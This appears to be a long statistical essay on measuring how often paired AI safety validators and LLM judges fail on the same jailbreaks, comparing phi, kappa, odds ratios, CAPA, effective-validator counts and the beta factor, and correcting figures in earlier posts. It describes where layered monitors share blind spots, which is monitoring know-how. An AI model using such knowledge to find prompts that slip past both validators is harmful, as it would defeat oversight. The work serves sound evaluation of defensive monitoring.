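In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far nine language-model judges make the same errors. Kohli chose phi over kappa because kappa mixes prevalence (how common errors are) with dependence, whereas phi isolates the dependence.

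Algebraically, this is not true in general. When two validators have equal failure rates, phi and kappa are identical at every level of prevalence, so anything that affects kappa affects phi equally. When the rates differ, kappa is smaller, but often by a trivial amount. On Kohli's main dataset, the judges' error rates ran from 28.2% to 35.6%. Kappa would be 1.4% smaller than phi for the two judges at those extremes, and the gap would be narrower for every other pair.

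Phi also changes with prevalence, even when a third measure, the odds ratio, stays the same. When Llama failed, the odds of Gemma failing were 14 to 11, or 1.27. When Llama resisted, they were 4 to 21, or 0.19. The odds ratio is therefore (21 × 14)/(11 × 4) = 6.7, where 1 would mean independence. At that odds ratio, phi is 0.44 if each validator fails on half the prompts. If each fails on 5%, phi and kappa are both 0.18.

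Real validators can show the same pattern. In Yang's study of agent actions, when "review" counted as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 8 of the 560 harmful actions and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95. The two models had 5 misses in common. The table compares that pair with the June models.

| | June pair | GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | 50% and 36% | 1.4% and 17% |
| Joint failures if independent | 18% | 0.24% |
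| Joint failures observed | 28% | 0.89% |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Odds ratio | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Phi as a share of its ceiling | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The second pair looks far more independent by phi, but it has a higher odds ratio than the first, and the two pairs' failures overlap to almost the same extent after adjusting for the ceiling. Five joint misses are too few for a precise estimate, but the measures disagree because of the failure rates, not sampling error.

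Yang planned to treat any phi between −0.30 and 0.30 as equivalent to independence, and included pairs of language-model judges to check that rule. The phi for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 fell within this range even though the two were clearly dependent, so he rejected the rule.

Kohli's preference for phi over kappa is sound in a narrower form. The formula for the effective number of validators, which converts correlation into a count of independent votes, requires a Pearson correlation, and phi is one. Kappa also shrinks faster than phi when the failure rates are very unequal, as the second column shows. But neither measure cleanly separates dependence from prevalence. Phi is a standard measure in genetics, but *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table*, a paper from that field, rejects it as a well-behaved measure of effect size because the table's totals confound it.

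Other coefficients share this problem. Brusco, Cradit and Steinley (2021), in *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients*, simulated pairs of yes-or-no variables at 15 combinations of base rates, from 10% to 90%. Some coefficients behaved alike throughout, but others resembled each other only at some base rates. A ranking of validator pairs can therefore depend on which coefficient the developer chooses.

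The odds ratio also has weaknesses. It becomes infinite when one validator never fails alone, which is common in small tests. Nor does it show how many harmful actions get past both validators. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 had the higher odds ratio, but together they let through fewer than 1 in 100 harmful actions. It is most useful to publish all four counts, because readers can compute any of these measures from them.

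### High agreement with a low kappa

GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 had the same result on 467 of the 560 actions, or 83%, but their kappa was only 0.07. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. It arises when one outcome is much more common than the other. Two validators that usually succeed will agree on most actions, whatever they do on the hard ones.

Suppose two validators each fail on 5 of 100 prompts, with 1 failure in common, so they agree on 92 prompts. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, which leaves little room for agreement above chance, and kappa is 0.16. If each validator instead failed on 50 prompts and they still agreed on 92, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.84.

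Silveira and Siqueira regard this behaviour as a defect. They computed a range of coefficients for all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with up to 68 observations, and concluded that kappa is unreliable when the counts are concentrated in one or two cells. They argue that good work normally produces such tables, since researchers want their raters to agree. One of the two coefficients they recommend is Holley and Guilford's G, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. This equals kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%.

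G suits their purpose, but it can't test whether failures are independent. If two validators each fail on 5% of prompts, independently of each other, they agree on 90.5% of prompts and their G is 0.81. Their kappa is 0, which is the right answer to the developer's question. The low kappa in the round-number example isn't misleading either. The 91 prompts that both validators handled correctly don't show whether their failures coincide, and the overlap was small on the prompts where at least one failed.

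The fixed-chance version is also called G or Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S. Warrens, in *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein’s S*, equates S with a kappa proposed by Brennan and Prediger. The fixed-chance version has also been reported as Cohen's kappa. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) checked an automated grader against their own labels. They agreed with the grader on 91% of 80 responses about whether the model had fulfilled a dangerous request, and on 79% of 104 responses about whether it had refused a harmless one. They assumed 50% agreement with a random rater and reported the results, 0.82 and 0.58, as Cohen's kappas.

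Cohen's version depends on how often the grader and the people each used each label. If both had put 80% of responses in the same category, chance agreement would be 68%, and the two kappas would fall to 0.72 and 0.34. The true figures may be much closer to the published ones, because Irpan and colleagues chose prompts on which the grader had rated two models' responses differently. If they labelled both responses each time, the grader's labels would split exactly in half, and chance agreement would be 50% however the people labelled them.

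The June data happen to have this property. Llama failed on exactly half the prompts, so chance agreement is 0.50 and G is 0.40, the same as kappa. A developer who used the wrong formula on these counts would get the right answer and might not notice the mistake until the next test.

### How the mix of prompts moves the numbers

Suppose the programmer had added 50 harmless prompts to the June test and neither model had made an error on them. The models' response to jailbreaks would be the same, but the "neither failed" cell would rise from 21 to 71, with these effects.

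| Measure | 50 jailbreaks | With 50 easy harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Joint rate if independent | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| Beyond-chance co-failure | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Odds ratio | 6.7 | 22.6 |
| Phi as a share of its ceiling | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Doubling the number of prompts by adding harmless ones that neither model fails on halves each model's failure rate. The joint failure rate predicted under independence then falls to a quarter of its former value, while the observed joint rate only halves, so the gap between them grows relative to what is possible. Adding fifty easy jailbreaks that both models resisted would have the same effect, so keeping harmless prompts in a separate table solves only part of the problem.

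Phi depends heavily on how many prompts the programmer includes that neither model fails on, and that number is partly a matter of taste. At least one model failed on only 29 of the June prompts. If the programmer had kept just those 29, phi would have been −0.31. Adding more and more easy prompts would have raised it towards 0.66. Phi values from two tests are therefore comparable only if the prompts are of similar difficulty.

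Ecologists have a related problem when they measure how often two species live in the same places, because they could add any number of sites where neither species occurs. Warrens describes several coefficients that leave out such sites, including the Jaccard coefficient. Here, at least one model failed 29 prompts and both failed 14 of them, so the Jaccard coefficient is 14/29, or 48%. Adding prompts that both models pass doesn't change it. But its value under independence depends on the failure rates, and would be 26% at the June rates, so it is useful alongside phi but can't replace it.

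Correlating the wrong columns causes a larger distortion. Suppose the two models were detectors and the programmer recorded whether each one approved or flagged the prompt, instead of whether it was right. Across the same 100 prompts, both would approve 64 (the 14 joint misses and the 50 harmless prompts) and both would flag 21. The phi between their verdicts would be 0.64.

Most of that correlation arises because both validators are usually right. In the first section's example of two accurate validators with independent errors, the errors have a phi of 0 and the verdicts have a phi of 0.81. The developer should therefore first compare each verdict with the correct label, and then compute the correlation between errors. On a set that contains only harmful prompts, the verdicts and the errors have the same correlation, because every approval is an error.

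### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used the same statistic in *Beyond accuracy* to study whether image-recognition networks work like human vision. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that they do, because two systems can be right equally often but wrong on different images. The researchers therefore recorded whether each system was right or wrong on each image and computed kappa from these records. They called the result error consistency.

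The 0.40 for the June models is an error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to errors. The separate name is useful because kappa was designed for raters without an answer key, and many papers apply it to the answers themselves. Two validators then get a higher kappa for both being right, as in the 0.64 example. Error consistency instead subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will be right or wrong together on 82% of questions, but their expected error consistency is zero.

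Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard networks with human observers on altered images, such as silhouettes and line drawings, and found two patterns that accuracy scores would not have shown. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another, even though people were more accurate. On two of the three kinds of altered image, the consistency between networks and people was close to zero.

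Two systems that use the same strategy must make similar errors, but similar errors don't prove that two systems share a strategy.

Geirhos and colleagues made the opposite choice to Kohli, using kappa and leaving out the Pearson correlation because earlier work had found it unsuitable as a measure of agreement. That objection is strong for continuous measurements, because if one instrument always gives twice the reading of another, their correlation is 1 although they never agree. The objection is weak for right-or-wrong data, since phi reaches 1 only when the two columns are identical. Where the failure rates were close, either measure would have given similar results in both papers.

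Developers may also meet Scott's pi, which has the same form as kappa but computes chance agreement as if both validators failed at their average rate. For the June pair, pi is 0.39. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reject it for comparing models because it ignores the difference between their accuracies. More importantly, pi is zero under independence only if the failure rates are equal, so it can't be used to test for independence.

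### CAPA: several answers and degrees of confidence

Error consistency has two limitations that matter when models choose among more than two answers. It treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they are different answers, and it ignores how confident the models were. Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, to address both. It keeps the formula for kappa and changes how observed and chance agreement are calculated:

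CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The developer calculates observed agreement by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option, adding the products for each question, and averaging these sums over all the questions. The result is how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. If a model outputs only its chosen answer, that option gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0.

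Chance agreement is the sum of two parts. The first is the product of the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option. The second is the product of the average probabilities they give to wrong options, divided by the number of wrong options. The division reflects the assumption that independent models spread their errors evenly, so two wrong answers to a four-option question match a third of the time. If questions have different numbers of options, the formula averages this fraction over the questions.

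In an invented example, two models answer 100 four-option questions, and each is right on 60. Both are right on 45 and both wrong on 25. Error consistency is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.38, regardless of which wrong answers they chose. For CAPA, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.413. If the models gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 25 questions, observed agreement is 0.55 and CAPA is 0.23. If they gave the same wrong answer on all 25, observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.49.

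Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can also differ from a comparison of top answers in other cases. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers differ, although their probabilities are almost identical. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01 for one model and 0.51 and 0.49 for the other, the top answers match, but the first model is nearly certain and the second is almost evenly split. A comparison of top answers would score the first case as complete disagreement and the second as complete agreement. CAPA's observed agreement on the question is nearly the same in both, at about 0.50 and 0.51.

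CAPA computed from probabilities can be 0 even for two identical models. Suppose two copies of a model give the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question. Observed agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, chance agreement is also 0.68, and CAPA is therefore 0. This is correct if each copy draws its answer at random from those probabilities, because their errors would then be independent. But if the deployed system always takes the most likely answer, the copies behave identically and a CAPA of 0 is wrong. Probabilities are therefore suitable only if the validators' verdicts in deployment are random draws from them.

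Goel and colleagues show that CAPA reduces to error consistency for approve-or-flag verdicts without probabilities, so the June pair scores 0.40 on both. The two measures can differ when validators have more than two possible verdicts, as with Yang's judges, which could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". If one judge answers "allow" and the other "warn" on an action that both should have blocked, CAPA counts a disagreement even though the harmful action still goes ahead. To estimate how often a pair will let a harmful action through, the developer should therefore reduce each verdict to stopped or not stopped and use phi or error consistency. CAPA is more useful for investigating whether two validators misread a prompt in the same way.

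## How much protection the second validator adds

A developer can work out how many more jailbreaks a second validator stops from the counts alone, without a coefficient. In the June data, if compliance counts as a miss, Gemma alone misses 18 of the 50 jailbreaks (36%) and the pair misses 14 (28%) under the strict rule, so the second validator stops 4 more. If the two failed independently, the pair would be expected to miss 9 (18%).

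The fair baseline is Gemma alone, because a developer who could run only one validator would keep the better one. Adding Llama stops 4 of the 18 jailbreaks that Gemma missed, whereas it would have stopped 9 if the two failed independently. The pair therefore achieves 4/9, or 44%, of the improvement predicted by multiplying their miss rates. The other 56% is H, the ratio of phi to its ceiling. For every pair with a positive phi, H is the share of the predicted improvement over the better validator that doesn't occur.

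Llama resisted half of all prompts, but only 22% of the ones Gemma missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in pairs of medical tests.

HARD IN SOFT OUT counts all 15 prompts on which the models disagreed, or 30% of the test, as cases where the second model helped. But the gain depends on which model a developer started with. Gemma resisted 11 of the 15 and Llama resisted the other 4, so adding Llama to Gemma gained 4 prompts, or 8% of the test, while adding Gemma to Llama gained 11.

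Under the lenient rule, 29 of the jailbreaks (58%) get through. If the two models failed independently, 68% would get through, so the overlap in their failures helped. Still, more jailbreaks get through than with either model alone. A developer would choose this rule only to block fewer harmless inputs.

### Why correlation hurts one rule and helps the other

Let c stand for the beyond-chance co-failure, which is 0.10 for the June pair. The miss rates under the two rules are then:

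strict rule = pA × pB + c

lenient rule = pA + pB − pA × pB − c

The strict rule leaks only the prompts that both validators miss, while the lenient rule leaks every prompt that at least one misses, so the two leak rates always add up to pA + pB. For the June pair, the leak rates are 28% and 58% and the miss rates are 50% and 36%, and each pair of rates adds up to 86%. Correlation concentrates the same total number of misses on fewer prompts, so more prompts have two misses and fewer have exactly one.

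For false alarms, the formulas for the two rules are swapped, so overlap lowers the false-alarm rate under the strict rule and raises it under the lenient one. The covariance in these formulas comes from harmless prompts and can differ from the covariance for jailbreaks.

The veterinary paper *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies the same four formulas to pairs of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, with one covariance for infected animals and another for healthy ones. A positive test corresponds to a flag, so the paper's "parallel" testing, in which one positive result is enough to classify the animal as positive, matches the strict rule here.

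The table shows two validators that each miss 5% of jailbreaks and flag 5% of harmless inputs, first with independent errors and then with a phi of 0.4 for both kinds of error.

| | Misses, independent | Misses, phi 0.4 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, phi 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0.25% | 2.15% | 9.75% | 7.85% |
| Lenient rule | 9.75% | 7.85% | 0.25% | 2.15% |

Every figure moves by the same 1.9 percentage points, but the change hurts a developer who uses the strict rule more than it helps. Misses rise to 8.6 times their former level, while false alarms fall by only a fifth. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test*, a study of tests for the horse disease glanders, states more generally that positive covariance reduces the gain from a second test under either rule. Under each rule, correlation brings back some of the errors that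 the rule is meant to reduce.

A medical case shows how much the gain from a second test can shrink. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 1,309 patients in Oxford who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of the 10 cancers and raised false alarms for 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer. If the second test had been equally accurate and independent of the first, acting on either positive result would have detected 99% of cancers and raised false alarms for 19% of patients without cancer.

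The second test found no new cancer, because it also missed the one that the first had missed. False alarms rose from 129 patients to 177 (13.6%), which is fewer than independence predicts but came with no gain in detection. Among patients with cancer, the phi between the two tests was 0.667. Although well below 1, this was the highest value possible, because the second test missed two cancers and the first missed only one. The result is fragile with only ten cancers, but it shows why a developer should look at the joint misses before the coefficient.

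### The effective number of validators

Many papers summarise dependence as an effective number of validators, written n_eff. This is the number of uncorrelated validators whose average would have the same variance as the average of the actual validators. The idea comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s. Two people from one household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing both yields less information than interviewing two strangers. Kish asked how many strangers would give an equally precise average.

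*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the derivation for yes-or-no votes. Record each of k validators' results as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose every column has the same variance v, which is p(1 − p) for a failure rate p, and every pair of columns has the same correlation, phi. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are k variances, each equal to v, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to phi × v. Averaging divides the sum by k, and so divides its variance by k²:

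variance of the average = [k × v + k(k − 1) × phi × v] / k² = v × [1 + (k − 1) × phi] / k

An average of m uncorrelated validators has variance v/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives Kish's formula:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1) × phi]

A pair of validators is equivalent to 2/(1 + phi) independent validators. The formula gives 2 when phi is 0 and 1 when phi is 1. The June pair's phi of 0.417 gives 2/1.417, or 1.41 validators.

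Adding validators at a constant positive phi raises n_eff toward 1/phi, but never past it. At the June value of phi, any number of validators would together be worth at most 2.4 uncorrelated ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this kind of limit for experts' numerical estimates and described the upper bounds as remarkably low.

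The derivation assumes equal variances, which for yes-or-no results means failure rates that are equal or add up to 100%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that when the variances differ, the formula describes an average of standardised errors, not of the errors themselves. The difference is negligible for the June pair, whose variances are 0.25 and 0.23. It is larger for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which missed 1.4% and 17% of harmful actions in Yang's study. The formula gives 1.75 for that pair, and a calculation with the actual variances gives 1.85.

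Kohli also assumes that all pairs of validators have roughly the same correlation. The variance formula for a simple average doesn't need this assumption, because it sums all the covariances and so depends only on their mean. But the mean doesn't show whether removing some validators would raise n_eff. If three of four validators are identical copies and the fourth is independent of them, the mean phi is 0.5 and n_eff is 1.6. Removing two of the copies raises n_eff to 2, because the copies no longer outweigh the independent validator in the average.

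Like phi, the formula needs errors from one kind of prompt at a time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies it to repeated judgements by the same model, separately for correct and incorrect answers. Pooling the two groups made two of the models' judgements appear much more correlated than those of the other models, but the difference disappeared when the groups were treated separately.

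### Correcting the published figures

HARD IN SOFT OUT reports an effective sample size of "35.3 out of 50" for the June pair and says the pair behaves like 1.75 independent judges. The two figures can't both be right, because 35.3 is 71% of 50 while 1.75 is 88% of 2. The first ratio is correct, so the pair behaves like 1.41 independent judges. The post doesn't show its calculation of 1.75, and the follow-up post gives 1.7 for the same data.

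The figure of 35.3 comes from 50/(1 + 0.417), which wrongly reduces the number of prompts to account for the correlation between models. Phi measures the correlation between two judgements of the same prompt, not the similarity between prompts. The test contains 50 prompts and 100 judgements. The correlation makes those 100 judgements equivalent to 70.6 uncorrelated ones, but the number of prompts is still 50.

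The distinction matters when someone pools the judgements to estimate an average. The two models failed in 43 of their 100 judgements, and treating these as 100 independent observations would make the 43% look more precise than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this mistake in a panel of ten language-model judges whose errors had a mean correlation of 0.206. A test that treated every vote as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. The study's alternative was to count each item as one observation, however many judges had voted on it. For the June data, that means 50 observations, one per prompt.

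The June post warns developers that such a pair gives "1.75x at best" instead of twice the safety. Correcting the figure to 1.41 wouldn't make this true, because n_eff is not a safety multiplier. Adding Llama reduced Gemma's misses from 18 to 14, a factor of 1.3, and adding Gemma reduced Llama's from 25 to 14, a factor of 1.8. If the two had failed independently, the factors would have been 2.0 and 2.8. A single n_eff can't describe both reductions, and the corrected value doesn't equal either one.

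The effective number n_eff describes an average, but the strict rule doesn't average the validators' results. It lets either validator reject an input, so its miss rate depends on how often both fail at once. An effective number for this rule has to be based on that joint failure rate.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang defines such a number, n_mult, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers describe a community's diversity by the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. Yang's version counts hypothetical independent layers with identical miss rates.

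Let g be the geometric mean of the validators' miss rates, which for a pair is √(pA × pB). If m independent layers each miss a share g of prompts, they all miss the same prompt at a rate of g to the power m. Setting this equal to the observed joint failure rate and taking logarithms gives:

n_mult = ln(joint failure rate) / ln(g)

For the June pair, g is √(0.50 × 0.36) = 0.424. The joint failure rate is 0.28, so n_mult is ln(0.28)/ln(0.424) = 1.48. If the failures had been independent, the joint rate would have been g² = 0.18, and n_mult would have been 2.

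The lowest possible n_mult for this pair is 1.19. It would occur with complete overlap, meaning that Llama failed on every prompt that Gemma failed on. The joint miss rate would then be Gemma's own 0.36, and n_mult would be ln(0.36)/ln(0.424) = 1.19. This minimum is above 1 because n_mult is measured in units of the average layer, and Gemma alone is better than that average. The minimum is 1 only when the two miss rates are equal, and it rises as they move apart.

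An n_mult without its floor can therefore be misleading. Yang's study included a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of harmful actions. Its pairings with the language-model judges had an n_mult of 1.91 to 1.97, which suggests near-independence, but the floors for those pairs were 1.83 to 1.88, so complete overlap would have scored almost as high. Yang recommends printing the floor beside the result and, where a comparison needs it, rescaling so that the floor becomes 0 and independence becomes 1. On that scale, the June pair scores 0.36. The earlier figure of 44% measures the same thing in percentage points of misses rather than logarithms.

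If a test has no joint failures, the logarithm is undefined, and the data give only a lower bound on n_mult. An n_mult above the number of layers means that the validators fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For the June pair, n_eff and n_mult happen to be close, at 1.41 and 1.48. They differ more when failures are rarer, as the next table shows for two validators with equal miss rates and phi fixed at 0.4.

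| Each validator's miss rate | Joint rate, independent | Joint rate, phi 0.4 | Ratio | n_eff | n_mult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 35% | 1.4 | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 4% | 10.4% | 2.6 | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.15% | 8.6 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.41% | 41 | 1.43 | 1.20 |

A developer who saw only phi, or only n_eff, would think these four pairs had the same problem. The lower rows matter more because deployed validators should miss few attacks. The multiplication argument is least reliable in the cases where, by that argument, the second validator seems to add the most protection.

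Phi does have the same meaning in all four rows. When both validators have miss rate p, the second stops a share (1 − p) × (1 − phi) of the first one's misses. If they failed independently, that share would be 1 − p, so when phi is 0.4 the second validator always stops 60% as many as independence predicts. At a 1% miss rate, it stops 59 of every 100 jailbreaks that the first one misses. The second validator may well be worth running, but it reduces the leak by a factor of about 2.5, rather than the factor of 100 expected under independence.

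Neither effective number measures how much the pair catches. Two validators that each miss 90% of jailbreaks independently have an n_eff and an n_mult of 2, but together they let 81% through. Yang warns of this when discussing the rule layer that missed 53% of the actions in an outside set. Even if such a layer fails independently of its partner, it still lets through about half of what its partner misses.

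Kohli calculated n_eff with the formula for correlated observations derived above. Yang misidentifies it as a different formula, Kish's effective sample size for weighted data, which divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Yang is still right that neither quantity is n_mult.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers dealt with shared failures in pumps, valves and sensors long before anyone combined language models. They usually measure these failures with the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model for shared failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

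Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* explains the beta-factor model, which splits each component's failure rate into an independent part and a part due to common causes, such as a power cut or a faulty calibration procedure. Beta is the common-cause share of the total rate, or equivalently the probability that a given failure has a common cause. The model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group at once.

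For two validators that each miss a small share p of prompts, a simplified version of the model gives a joint failure rate of about (1 − beta)² × p² + beta × p. If p is 5% and beta is 10%, the first term, for independent misses, is 0.2%, and the second, for misses with a common cause, is 0.5%. The common cause therefore accounts for most of the joint misses, even though it accounts for only a tenth of each validator's misses. If the developer halves both miss rates without changing beta, the joint rate falls from 0.7% to 0.3%, whereas it would fall to a quarter of its original value if the failures were independent. In this range, phi is a little under 0.10, which is close to beta.

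The beta factor rises with dependence, while n_mult falls, and beta alone isn't enough to tell how many layers a stack is worth. Both measures use a geometric mean. When components differ, Rausand and Lundteigen use the geometric mean of their failure rates as a representative value in their slides, but warn that this works only if the rates are similar. The floor of n_mult guards against the same problem of dissimilar rates.

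The model assumes that some prompts make both validators fail for a shared reason, and that the validators fail independently on all the others. Applied to the June counts, it implies about 12 prompts of the first kind. Of the other 38, Llama failed on 13 and Gemma on 6, which should produce about two more joint failures by coincidence (13 × 6/38), for a total of 14. Under these assumptions, the shared reason explains about 12 joint failures, although only 5 more occurred than the 9 expected under independence. The figures differ because the 9 is calculated from overall failure rates that already include the shared failures.

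Beta would be about a half for Llama (12 of 25 failures) and two thirds for Gemma (12 of 18). The checklist in IEC 61508 assigns sensors a beta between 1% and 10%, but the comparison is loose because hardware fails over time and the June prompts were attacks. The four counts can't show whether the beta-factor model is right, since they fit just as well if prompts vary gradually in difficulty and no single cause exists. They do rule out reading "5 extra joint failures" as "5 prompts with a shared cause".

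Engineers who find a high beta look for what the components have in common, such as design, software or maintenance staff. HARD IN SOFT OUT began a similar search in a comment on the June post, noting that many of the 14 joint failures were direct injections and "leak" prompts, which a simple rule might have caught.

### A second model that contradicts the first

No value of the beta factor can describe validators that fail together less often than chance predicts. The follow-up experiment, in which Gemma had to attack Llama's verdict, produced that pattern. HARD IN SOFT OUT reports a phi of −0.80, agreement on 10% of the prompts, and a beyond-chance co-failure of −20 percentage points. These figures are consistent with each validator failing on about half of the 50 prompts and both failing on only two or three, compared with about 12 if their failures were independent.

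Llama's and Gemma's results depend on each other more strongly in the second experiment than in the first. Guessing that Gemma's result matched Llama's would have been right 70% of the time in the first experiment, while guessing the opposite of Llama's result would have been right 90% of the time in the second.

These figures don't give a miss rate for the pair, because Gemma's objections were not verdicts on the prompts. But suppose an objection did count as a verdict, and consider the extreme case of a second validator that always reverses the first.

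Under the strict rule, the pair stops every input, because this contradictor flags everything that the first validator approves. The pair looks ideal on a test made up only of jailbreaks, where its miss rate is zero, but it also stops every harmless input. Under the lenient rule, the pair passes every input. The developer could get either result without running either model. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same extreme for two medical tests that always disagree. Acting on either positive result would detect every case of the disease but also diagnose every healthy person with it.

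Negative correlation can be useful. Suppose one validator misses some encoded requests and catches all the role-play ones, a second does the reverse, and both approve nearly all harmless inputs. Like a validator and its contradictor, they would never miss the same jailbreak, and they would make an excellent pair under the strict rule. The two pairs could have indistinguishable results on jailbreaks and differ only on harmless prompts.

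The effective numbers of validators are not useful here. For a phi of −0.80, Kish's formula gives 2/0.2, or 10 effective validators, while the follow-up post gives 4.4 without showing a calculation. For a second validator that always contradicts the first, the formula gives infinity. One column has a 1 wherever the other has a 0, so their average is always one half and its variance is zero. Under the formula, zero variance means the average is extremely precise, even though it contains no information about the prompt.

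Kohli checked n_eff with a second method, which divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix (roughly, the variance along the direction in which the judges vary most). For a pair, that eigenvalue is 1 plus the absolute value of phi. The two methods gave 2.18 and 2.16 for Kohli's panel, but they give 10 and 1.11 for the follow-up pair. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* uses a convention under which the effective number of judges cannot exceed the actual number, which rules out a result like 10 for a pair. When phi is negative, it is better to report the joint miss rate and the false alarm rate instead of n_eff.

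A second validator that ignores the input and flags half of everything at random illustrates the same point with a phi of zero. Its failures are independent of any other validator's, so n_eff and n_mult are both 2, apart from chance variation. Pairing it with Gemma under the strict rule would reduce the miss rate from 36% to 18%, well below the 28% achieved with Llama. By every measure that uses only the jailbreaks, the random validator is a better partner for Gemma than Llama is, but it would also block half of the harmless inputs that Gemma approves.

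Among the inputs that the first validator approves, a useful second validator must flag a larger share of the harmful ones than of the harmless ones. The coin flags half of each group, and the contradictor flags all of both. Llama resisted 22% of the jailbreaks that Gemma complied with, but the June test had no harmless prompts, so the share of those that Llama would refuse is unknown. If Llama refused 2% of the harmless requests that Gemma accepted, it would be eleven times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one. Medical statisticians call this figure a likelihood ratio, and Fanshawe and colleagues list it among the ways to measure what an additional test contributes.

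Disagreement alone can't show how much protection another validator adds, although HARD IN SOFT OUT treats it as the signal and reports three times as much disagreement for the follow-up pair as for the original. The programmer also tried a small classifier as a third model, and reported that it disagreed with Llama and Gemma on about 20% of the prompts where those two agreed, or about 7 of 35. A strict rule with three validators would cut the leak from 28% to 14% if all 7 were among the joint failures, but would leave it at 28% if both models had resisted all 7.

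Even if a second validator passes the likelihood-ratio test, adjusting the first may provide the same protection at lower cost. If the first validator returns a score, the developer can lower its cut-off so that it flags more inputs. Like adding a second validator, this reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose a pair under the strict rule misses 4% of jailbreaks and stops 3% of harmless inputs. If the first validator alone also misses 4% when its cut-off is set to stop 3% of harmless inputs, the second adds cost and delay but no protection. Comparing the pair with the best single validator at the same false alarm rate shows whether using both improves protection.

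## How precise the result is: sample size, repeated runs and label errors

HARD IN SOFT OUT reports the June figures without margins of error. Another 50 prompts of the same kind would have given different counts, and with so few prompts the difference could be large. The table adds a 95% confidence interval to each figure. If a developer repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

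| Measure | June result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 28% | 17% to 42% |
| Beyond-chance co-failure | 10 points | 4 to 16 points |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.66 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| Odds ratio | 6.7 | 1.8 to 25 |
| Effective number of validators | 1.41 | 1.20 to 1.71 |

If the two failure rates are exactly as measured, adding Llama cuts Gemma's miss rate from 36% to 22% if phi is 0.17, but only to 34% if phi is 0.66. The test therefore shows that the failures are correlated, but not whether Llama is a useful second validator or a nearly redundant one.

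The interval for beyond-chance co-failure lies entirely above zero. The interval for the joint failure rate includes 18%, the rate predicted under independence, but this doesn't conflict with the other rows because the 18% is also an estimate from the same 50 prompts. A set with more hard prompts would raise both models' failure rates, and therefore the predicted rate. The interval for beyond-chance co-failure accounts for this.

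### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap is the most general way to get such intervals, because it works for any measure computed from the test. The developer draws 50 prompts at random from the original 50, putting each one back before the next draw. Each prompt keeps both models' results, because drawing each model's results separately would destroy the correlation between them. The developer then recalculates phi, repeats the process several thousand times, and uses the range that holds the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

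*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein et al., 2025) recommends the bootstrap for calculating intervals for Cohen's kappa on two classifiers' errors, which researchers had often published without them. The table uses large-sample formulas for phi, kappa and beyond-chance co-failure, and these give nearly the same ranges as the bootstrap at these counts. Geirhos and colleagues note that later work found the interval in Cohen's original paper to be wrong, so a developer who prefers a formula for kappa needs a different one.

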